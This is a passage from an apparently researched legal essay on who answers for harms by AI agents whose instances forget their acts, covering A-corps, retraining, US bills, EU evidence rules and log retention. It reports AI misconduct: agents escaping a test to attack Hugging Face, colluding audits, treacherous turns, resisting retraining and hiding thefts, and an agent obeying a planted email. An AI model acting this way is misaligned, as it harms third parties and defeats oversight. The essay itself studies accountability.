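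The incentive mechanism also assumes part of what it is meant to produce, because it begins with a key-holder that has goals and protects the A-corp's assets to further them. If the key passes from one instance to the next, we need a reason to expect the next instance to pursue the same goals. Identical weights and instructions would help, but an email, a summary or a change of model could alter the goals. Instances of one model may also be poor guards against each other. *The Pando Problem* suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fight. A real fight is hard because each hand "knows" too much about the other, and staging one is much easier. Copies of a model that audit each other might similarly stage an audit without really checking each other.

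Selection is the stronger mechanism because it doesn't require any instance to care about the future. But it works only after failures, some of which will have hurt people. It also favours A-corps that stay solvent, whether or not they obey the law, so one that steals price lists without being caught would outcompete an honest one. Human owners complicate both mechanisms because they could keep a badly run A-corp alive with new money or take out its assets as dividends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may not want to fund an AI's private goals, but think a profitable A-corp's owner might let its AIs spend some money on those goals, as a kind of salary.

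The A-corp's assets also limit the penalty. Suppose a court imposes a penalty of 30 on an A-corp that owns only 16. At a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected loss is 8, which doesn't deter a theft worth 10. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could hold them personally liable if they had given the A-corp too little capital or used it for fraud. A minimum capital requirement would be a more direct solution.

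These objections leave a more modest case for A-corps. Even if A-corps never develop stable goals, they would give victims a named defendant with assets. That is enough to compensate them and deter the owners, but it doesn't show that the law can deter the AIs.

Arbel and colleagues reply to three other objections, including that they treat software like people. They say they mean only that AI agents behave in ways that tend to bring about certain results. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This fairly answers anyone who thinks deterrence requires fear, but it doesn't show that goals last from one instance to the next. A model can also respond to a penalty described in a simulation without being influenced by the prospect of a real one that arrives after its session.

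Another worry is a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. An A-corp might help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs will seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's assets are visible and can be legally confiscated. They add that a lawful way to acquire wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that A-corps that benefit from trade would help resist a rogue one. This would help against an AI that still expects courts to be able to enforce penalties, but an AI strong enough to ignore the courts would have little reason to fear a penalty of any size.

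Critics also fear that A-corps would let AIs control much of the economy. Defenders of A-corps respond that the wealth from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money and keep them out of critical sectors. But this response assumes that voters will keep control of governments as AIs become richer, which is part of what the critics doubt.

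On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" that AI agents would run. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that corporate personhood would become a way to control AI if companies had to register, disclose their owners and hold credentials that the state can revoke. They concede that the bill contains none of these requirements. It would make a company pay for harm its agents cause but give victims no way to identify the company.

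### Retraining: punishment, repair or recall?

Retraining does not depend on what an instance cares about. If the developer changes the weights so that the model no longer downloads files without permission, every later instance behaves differently without knowing why. The developer can check the result by rerunning Monday's context on the new weights.

Retraining the model doesn't fit the usual definition of punishment, though people may call it that. Abbott and Sarch use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition, under which punishment must be unpleasant, be for breaking a legal rule, and fall on the actual or supposed offender for that offence. People other than the offender must also impose it deliberately and with legal authority. A developer that retrains a model on its own initiative has no such authority. A court order would supply it, but nobody knows whether retraining is unpleasant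 for a model, and nearly all the instances that run on the new weights had nothing to do with the theft.

Retraining fixes the model but doesn't compensate the rival for its loss. Retraining is most like a product recall. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that carmakers recall models they find defective, and suggests something similar for an AI model that is dangerously likely to go rogue. A recall covers every copy, makes the manufacturer do the work, and doesn't require anyone to blame the product. But the comparison works only if the model is defective. If any reasonable model would have taken the list because the firm told it to, the firm needs to change its instructions.

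In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard reform as perhaps the most important function of sanctions on AI agents, because a sanction can act as feedback that corrects the agent. Using the same process as a threat is risky. Arbel and colleagues note that an AI may resist changes to its goals because it could then no longer pursue its current ones. Such an agent might avoid theft for fear of retraining, but it would also have a reason to hide any theft it committed. To avoid creating a similar incentive, OpenAI's confession training let the model keep its reward when it confessed. It is probably wiser to present retraining as maintenance.

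Training could also reduce the need for penalties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions on AI agents, including disabling them, cancelling their registration, confiscating their assets and modifying or destroying them, but says these are difficult to design. It contrasts using sanctions with building agents that treat the law as a reason for action in itself, and so obey it even when no sanction follows. Nerantzi and Sartor agree that developers could build such an agent, but prefer one that weighs penalties as costs. A single mechanism would then cover both civil and criminal law, and the agent could break a contract and pay damages when that leaves everyone better off.

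For an agent made up of short-lived instances, the law-abiding design has an advantage that seems more important, which is that it works even if the instance doesn't care about any part of the penalty. But it depends on training that reliably produces obedience, which no developer can yet guarantee, so it can't replace limits that the firm's software enforces.

### Ships, slaves and copies

Sometimes nobody can find a human to penalise. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, leaving no owner to sue if it then causes harm. They think such cases will become common, and that a rule requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would fail when the sponsor died or hid behind anonymous companies.

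Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model. It lets a claimant sue a ship itself, which is useful because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or concealed. A court can have the ship arrested, and if the owners don't appear and pay, it can sell the ship or its cargo to satisfy the claim. None of this requires anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software.

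They take a second model from Roman law, in which an owner could give an enslaved person a fund called a *peculium* to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance to cover claims arising from an AI agent's actions. If the purchasing firm had set aside €100,000, the supplier and the rival could claim against it without anyone having to decide which instance had done what.

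Both models are better suited to compensation than to deterring the agent. The risk that a court will sell a ship can't influence the ship, but it gives the owners a reason to hire a better captain. The peculium paid creditors, and it could also influence the enslaved person who managed it, because a human being could remember a loss and anticipate another. An AI instance that ends on Monday may not be able to remember a past penalty or anticipate a future one.

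Software is also much easier to copy than a ship, so seizing one copy achieves little if another is running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which a failed company's owners set up to escape its debts. Money is harder to duplicate, so they suggest tying each registered identity to a substantial deposit. They also suggest recording which agents created which. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration, and other agents would then refuse to deal with it for fear of being sanctioned themselves. As with discarded IDs, this works only if somebody recognises the copy.

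They also describe a version in which responsibility spreads through an agent's relationships. The agents that supervised the offender might face extra monitoring, and later agents from the same line might start on probation. The purchasing agent's successors would then carry a record of the theft even if they did not remember it. This would also burden some agents that had done nothing wrong, and through them their owners.

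### The case for penalising only people and companies

Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that governments shouldn't do it. They focus on crimes that nobody can fairly trace to a culpable person. For example, two expert programmers each write part of a self-driving car's software, and the parts interact in a way neither could have foreseen, causing the car to deliberately hit people in striped shirts. Punishing the AI might deter some developers and owners and express society's disapproval. But it would require radical changes to the law, confuse the idea of guilt, harm people connected to the AI and perhaps lead to demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, and possibly wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

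*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Holding AI agents criminally responsible would mean making them legal persons, which it calls impractical, and it is unclear whether anyone could punish them. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law separates deterrence from punishment. In its account, AI agents, like young children, can act intentionally without being culpable. People can build a deterrent into an agent's decision-making beforehand, but it is proper to punish only the humans who fail to do so or who delegate to the agent carelessly.

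The earlier arithmetic supports this view whenever there is a firm to penalise. The purchasing firm will still exist when the fine arrives and will bear all of it. Suppose the firm could restrict its agent to approved servers at a cost of 2. With a 0.5 chance of detection and a penalty of 30, it would spend 2 to avoid an expected loss of 15. Its managers can calculate this without knowing whether Monday's instance cares about Thursday's, and the restriction will bind even an instance that cares about neither.

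Arbel and colleagues are right that some harms would happen even if the owner took every reasonable precaution. A fine can't make a careful owner prevent those harms, but the money can still compensate the victim, and the fine may discourage people from using agents whose risks outweigh their benefits. An agent with no living owner is the hardest case for Abbott and Sarch's approach, but a court could still use the agent's money to compensate victims and have its hosting company shut it down, without deciding whether the agent deserved either.

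## Which liability rules cover a forgotten act, and who must keep the record?

If courts can collect money only from people and companies, the rival has to prove a case against one of them. This is harder under some liability rules than others, because some require proof of facts that only Monday's transcript could show.

If a court decides that software can't be an employee, the rival can't rely on employer liability, but it could still sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. *Strict liability* for dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The owner has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions.

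| Rule | What the rival must prove | Can it do so when the instance and its transcript are gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone was careless, and this caused the theft | Sometimes, if the carelessness was in the agent's settings |
| Product liability | The agent or model was defective, and the defect caused the theft | With difficulty, mainly by testing the same model |
| Strict liability | The firm's agent took the list, and the rival lost money | Usually, from its own server's records |

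A negligence claim against the firm may not need a transcript. If the firm let its agent reach any server on the internet, and a list of approved servers would have blocked the download, it doesn't matter what Monday's instance was trying to do. The rival needs only the agent's settings and the records from its own server. But if the complaint is that the firm wrote vague instructions or failed to filter planted emails, the rival has to show that this failure led to the theft, and the best evidence of that was in Monday's context.

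In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders. Negligence also covers only harm that the defendant could have foreseen. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas writes that AI strains the traditional rules at two points, foreseeability and causation, because models can fail in unpredictable ways.

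To claim product liability, the rival must first persuade a court that the agent is a product, which American courts have begun to accept. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead against a chatbot's developer because the app could count as a product. The rival must then distinguish a defect in the model from whatever the firm added to it. Nobody can rerun the theft without Monday's context, but the weights may still exist, in which case the model can be tested on similar tasks. If it took files without permission in 200 out of 1,000 tests, that would be decent evidence of a defect, though not proof that the defect caused this theft.

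Strict liability is the easiest kind to prove but the least likely to apply. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose it on developers of the most powerful systems. The bill is limited to catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a stolen price list.

### The worry that nobody is liable

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave a name, the *responsibility gap*, to the fear that nobody can rightly answer for what a learning machine does. His argument was roughly this:

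1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the manufacturer or the operator can do this.
3. A machine that learns changes how it behaves, and neither of them can predict the result.
4. So neither has enough control to be responsible, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible anyway.

The first step is the weak one, because the tiger's owner chose to keep a tiger, even if the owner can't predict which day it will bite. Likewise, a firm fully controls its choice to give an unpredictable agent a credit card and an internet connection. That choice is a good enough reason to make the firm pay. It doesn't make anyone at the firm a thief, so Matthias may still be right about blame for the particular act.

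Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in October 2026 that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "And yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The agent itself can't be held liable because it isn't a legal person, as Adrian McCullagh argues in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop models.

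When an agent forgets what it did, the victim may also be unable to prove that the conditions for liability are met, even if a rule makes someone liable. A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability suits AI because the harms are likely to be fairly traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. However, tracing a harm this way is possible only as long as someone keeps the records.

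### Hugging Face and the missing intention

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of agents doing something that would have been a crime if a person had done it. According to Rutherford (2026), Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after four and a half days and more than 17,600 automated attacks. Eight days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Rep. Lieu's office adds that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four other services.

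The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that no human directly told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The staff who set the agents up intended to run a test. The agents, as far as anyone can describe their aims, were trying to get in, but they are not persons who can commit an offence. A company normally intends what its people intend, and none of them seems to have intended the unauthorised access.

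Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal without malice, but by methods that nobody authorised. That describes Monday's instance fairly well. If nobody at the purchasing firm wanted the rival's price list, the firm probably didn't violate the hacking statute.

Victims can also sue under this statute, but the defendant must have violated it, so a civil claim has to meet the same requirement. The statute expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so victims can't use such a claim to avoid that requirement.

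The obstacle at Hugging Face was a lack of human intent, which an agent could not have supplied even if it had remembered every surviving message. Those messages were good enough for METR to count. But logs could matter if they showed when somebody found out. If an engineer at OpenAI had noticed on the second day that the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them carry on, the engineer's intent would be much easier to prove. The evidence would probably be an alert and a record of when somebody opened it.

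Rutherford reports that the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko is more confident and thinks existing law already makes whoever deployed the agent liable. His view is plausible for negligence, since a company that tests hacking agents should foresee that they might escape. It is much less convincing for the hacking statute.

At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed amending the statute so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties.

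### American laws and bills

California's AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously but allows others, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The rival therefore still has to prove the rest of its case, and AB 316 does nothing to preserve the evidence.

The most detailed federal proposal is the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved one of these:

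- The developer designed the system without reasonable care.
- It failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Here the developer would have to pay even if it had taken "all possible care".

In each case the claimant would also have to prove that this caused the harm. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer couldn't avoid liability merely because it never meant its model to take files.

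One provision could help when the instance is gone, because it would let a court in a claim over careless design infer that a defect caused the harm, even without proof of a specific defect. The incident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it couldn't be solely the result of other causes. The second condition is difficult to meet for a forgotten act, because the rival can't examine the other causes without the transcript. But because of the word "solely", the rival wouldn't have to rule out a planted email, as long as it showed that the email wasn't the whole explanation.

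In the pumps case, the bill would not make the firm liable if it had used the agent as the developer intended, and a court would have to dismiss the firm if the developer was within its reach and able to pay. The firm would be liable in the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The official summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, confirms that the firm could then try to recover the money from the developer.

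The rival might not be able to sue. The bill refers to harm to businesses and counts financial injury as harm, but its enforcement section lets only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals bring a case. Read literally, that section excludes companies.

The bill would give claimants four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. It wouldn't require anyone to keep logs for that long, or at all. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* also notes that a claimant needn't propose a better design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

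Hawley's later bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, written with Senator Chris Murphy, addresses the problem from Hugging Face directly by amending the hacking statute. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out its main terms. An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

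Under the test for developers, a court examines safeguards and test results instead of intent. A developer has records of both, and the court can examine them long after every instance of the agent has ended. The test for operators is harder for the accuser to meet. The pump firm can hardly have known that its purchasing agent would break into anything, so this bill would give the rival a better claim against the developer than against the firm.

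Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go furthest, since Stanciuc describes it as holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under such a rule, the victim would not have to prove carelessness, but somebody would still have to show which agent did the damage.

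| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | What the victim must show besides the harm and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force in California since January 2026 | Anyone already liable under other rules | Whatever those rules require |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill of September 2025, not passed | Mainly the developer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026, not passed | Operators and developers | What the operator knew, or which safeguards the developer lacked |
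| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Developers | No carelessness |

The first bill, *S. 2937* (US Senate, 2025), went to the Judiciary Committee. Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while LaCasse wrote of plans to introduce it. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they are preparing new legislation on company liability.

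The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Lawsuits are available sooner, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls them one of the main ways to get redress while federal legislation moves slowly.

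But the threat of a lawsuit deters only if the victim could win, and a victim who can't see the agent's transcript or make anyone keep it has little chance. Relying on lawsuits therefore requires at least a new rule about records. It also fits badly with the "light-touch" federal framework that The Fulcrum describes, under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability and developers wouldn't answer for misuse by third parties.

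### Europe's rules on evidence

The European Union has done more than the United States about the victim's problem of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but with considerable help:

1. The victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
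2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the victim has shown they are likely.
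5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a manufacturer that deleted Monday's transcript that night can truthfully say it has handed over everything it has. The victim would then have to rely on the fourth step. The directive lists complexity as one source of difficulty but doesn't say it is the only one, so a court could reasonably count missing records as another.

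None of this helps the rival, because only human beings can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally, but not lost sales. A family could claim, for example, if an agent in charge of their heating let the pipes freeze.

A companion proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered fault-based claims by any victim, including companies. For high-risk AI systems, it would have let courts order a defendant to disclose *or preserve* evidence, and presume that a defendant who disobeyed had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that suffers purely financial harm must rely on each country's ordinary rules on fault.

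The EU does require some records in advance. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

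A purchasing agent isn't high-risk under the Act, so its owner has no duty under these articles to keep anything. Even for the systems they cover, six months is short. A rejected job applicant who first suspects discrimination in the seventh month may find that the employer has already lawfully deleted the log.

Courts can also narrow the gap by treating an AI's output as the company's own. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers. On this reasoning, the victim doesn't need to find out what the model intended or remembers.

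The victim still has to prove what the summary said. A generated summary may be different in the next search, and the instance that wrote it has no memory of it. A person whom Google's AI described as a criminal would need a screenshot, like the one Jake Moffatt used against Air Canada, or access to Google's logs.

### What courts do when the record is gone

An English court faced a version of this problem in 1722, in *Armory v Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't give them back. Nobody could prove what the stones were worth. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*, meaning the court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party who made it disappear.

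For electronic records, American federal courts now use a more cautious version. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, works in stages:

1. The party must have had a duty to keep the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it.
3. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure that harm, but no more than necessary.
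4. Only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the information can the court presume it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Suppose the firm's system deletes every transcript at midnight, and the rival's lawyer writes three weeks after the theft. On Monday night nobody foresaw a lawsuit, so the firm had no duty under this rule to keep the transcript and faces no sanction. If a transcript survived until the letter arrived, the firm had to switch off the deletion. If it carelessly failed to do so and the transcript was lost, the judge might let the jury hear about the loss, but couldn't tell the jury to assume that the transcript would have hurt the firm's case.

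Leaving automatic deletion on can count as intentionally withholding evidence. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and Google left that choice to each employee even after it had a duty to preserve evidence for antitrust litigation over its app store. In 2023 the judge found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and the jury in Epic Games's case could assume that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google. An agent's memory settings are a close parallel, but the ruling depended on a duty that already existed, and most agents forget long before anyone has complained.

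Rule 37(e) has two further gaps. It covers information that a party stored and then lost, so it doesn't reach a firm whose software never recorded anything. Its presumption also requires intent, which causes the same problem as in the hacking statute. If a later instance of the agent deletes old files during the dispute, including the transcript, the firm can say that no person there intended to destroy evidence. A court could still blame the firm for failing to restrain its agent, but that is carelessness, which isn't enough for the presumption.

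### Should whoever controls the log bear the risk?

A stricter rule would look at control instead of intent. If a party controlled whether a record was kept, and a competent business in its position would have kept one, the court would presume against that party on any point the record would have settled. The other side would first have to make a plausible case from its own evidence. The party could rebut the presumption, and it wouldn't apply if, say, an unpreventable fire had destroyed the record.

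Older rules in other fields already work like this. Under Germany's Civil Code, if a doctor fails to record an essential treatment in a patient's file, or doesn't keep the file for the required ten years, courts presume that the doctor never gave the treatment. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that when an employer had kept poor records of working hours, employees could prove their unpaid hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to disprove them. The rival can't say what the firm's agent did, much as a patient under anaesthetic can't say what the surgeon did.

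An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument from incentives. Suppose the rival claims €100,000 and courts find intent in one deletion out of ten. If the transcript survives, the rival wins 90% of the time when the firm was at fault and 10% of the time when it wasn't. If the transcript is gone, the court can't tell whether the firm was at fault, and the rival wins 30% of the time unless the court presumes against the firm, in which case the rival wins 90% of the time.

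| What happened to the transcript | Firm at fault expects to pay | Firm not at fault expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | €90,000 | €10,000 |
| Deleted, and courts never presume anything | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Deleted, and courts presume only if they find intent | €36,000 | €36,000 |
| Deleted, and courts always presume | €90,000 | €90,000 |

Under the rule in the third row, which is close to current American law, deleting records saves a firm at fault €54,000 and costs an innocent firm €26,000. A firm has to decide whether to delete before it knows whether it will be at fault. With these figures, it does better to delete if it expects more than about a third of the claims against it to be justified, so firms with the worst agents have the strongest reason to keep no records. Under the rule in the last row, no firm gains by deleting, and most could lose money.

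The last row also shows the main unfairness, since an innocent firm without a transcript expects to pay €90,000. It could have avoided this by keeping the transcript, but a small business that never opened the settings page may not have known to do so. The requirement that a *competent* business would have kept the record therefore matters a lot. Courts might expect much more of a firm whose agent can spend €20,000 a day than of a shop whose agent answers questions about opening hours.

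Keeping an agent's transcripts longer increases the risk to privacy, because they can contain employees' messages, customers' addresses and other personal information that thieves could steal or managers could snoop through. In 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended after a few months. A record-keeping rule for agents could do less harm to privacy if it focused on agents that spend money, sign things or enter other people's systems. Their owners could also lock the records so that they can be opened only in a dispute.

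Data protection law raises a more technical objection. EU law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and people can often demand erasure. Exceptions cover data that someone needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and data that the law requires them to keep. The first exception probably doesn't justify storing everything for ever in case someone sues. Legislators would therefore have to set a fixed period for keeping logs, because otherwise a firm would face a fine for keeping a log and a presumption against it for deleting the log. The firm would have a legal duty to keep the log until the period ended, and could then delete the log without facing the presumption.

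Storing transcripts costs little. A million tokens of text take up about four megabytes, so a firm that ran a thousand sessions of that size every day would add roughly 1,500 gigabytes a year. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's transcripts would cost around $30 a month. Images and video would cost more. The larger expense comes when lawyers have to search the transcripts and remove other people's secrets before handing them over. Firms that did nothing wrong bear part of that cost, and requiring the claimant to present a plausible case first is the main protection against speculative demands for records.

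Control over the records is sometimes divided. The firm may set how long transcripts last, while a provider holds the technical logs and the developer decides when to retire the model needed to rerun what the agent did on Monday. The AI Act's phrase "under their control" suggests, sensibly, that each party bears the risk for the records it could have kept. Companies will try to shift this risk by contract. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses, and the AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

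The rule also shouldn't apply in criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt and a defendant shouldn't be convicted because a file is missing.

### The pump firm with and without its logs

The supplier hardly needs the firm's logs, because it holds the signed order and can sue for breach of contract. But the dispute over the price list depends a lot on what the firm kept.

Suppose first that the firm has the full transcript and a history of the agent's settings. The transcript shows that a planted email told Monday's instance where to find the list, and the settings show that the agent could reach any server. The firm can use these records to prove that nobody at the firm wanted the theft, which should defeat a claim under the hacking statute. But the same records also prove that restricting the agent to approved servers would have prevented the theft, which is most of the rival's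 negligence case.

Even if the rival could prove what happened, a negligence claim might fail, because courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss between strangers. The rival might do better with a claim for misuse of a trade secret, if its prices were secret enough to qualify. That claim usually requires the firm to have known, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained the information improperly. The rival's letter gives the firm reason to know, even if its agent has forgotten the act, and any later use of the prices is much harder to excuse.

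Now suppose the firm deleted everything at midnight. The rival's server shows the download, and investigators have traced it to the firm's account. The firm suggests that a planted email caused it, and the rival suspects that a manager asked for the list. Under Rule 37(e) the court presumes neither, and the rival, which has to prove its case, probably fails to show that a manager was involved. Under the stricter rule, the court would presume that someone at the firm gave the instruction unless the firm could show otherwise, for instance with the manager's messages from that day. It is hard to see why a competent firm would have kept no records for an agent with a €20,000 budget and access to the open internet.

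The missing record would also weaken the firm's own claims. Suppose the firm believes the vendor's software dropped the €20,000 limit from an automatic summary, and wants the vendor to cover its loss on the pumps. To prove that, it would need the conversation as it stood before and after the summary. If the firm chose to delete both versions, it should bear the loss itself. If the vendor's software discarded the original and gave the firm no way to save it, the court should presume that the original contained the limit, because the vendor controlled the record.
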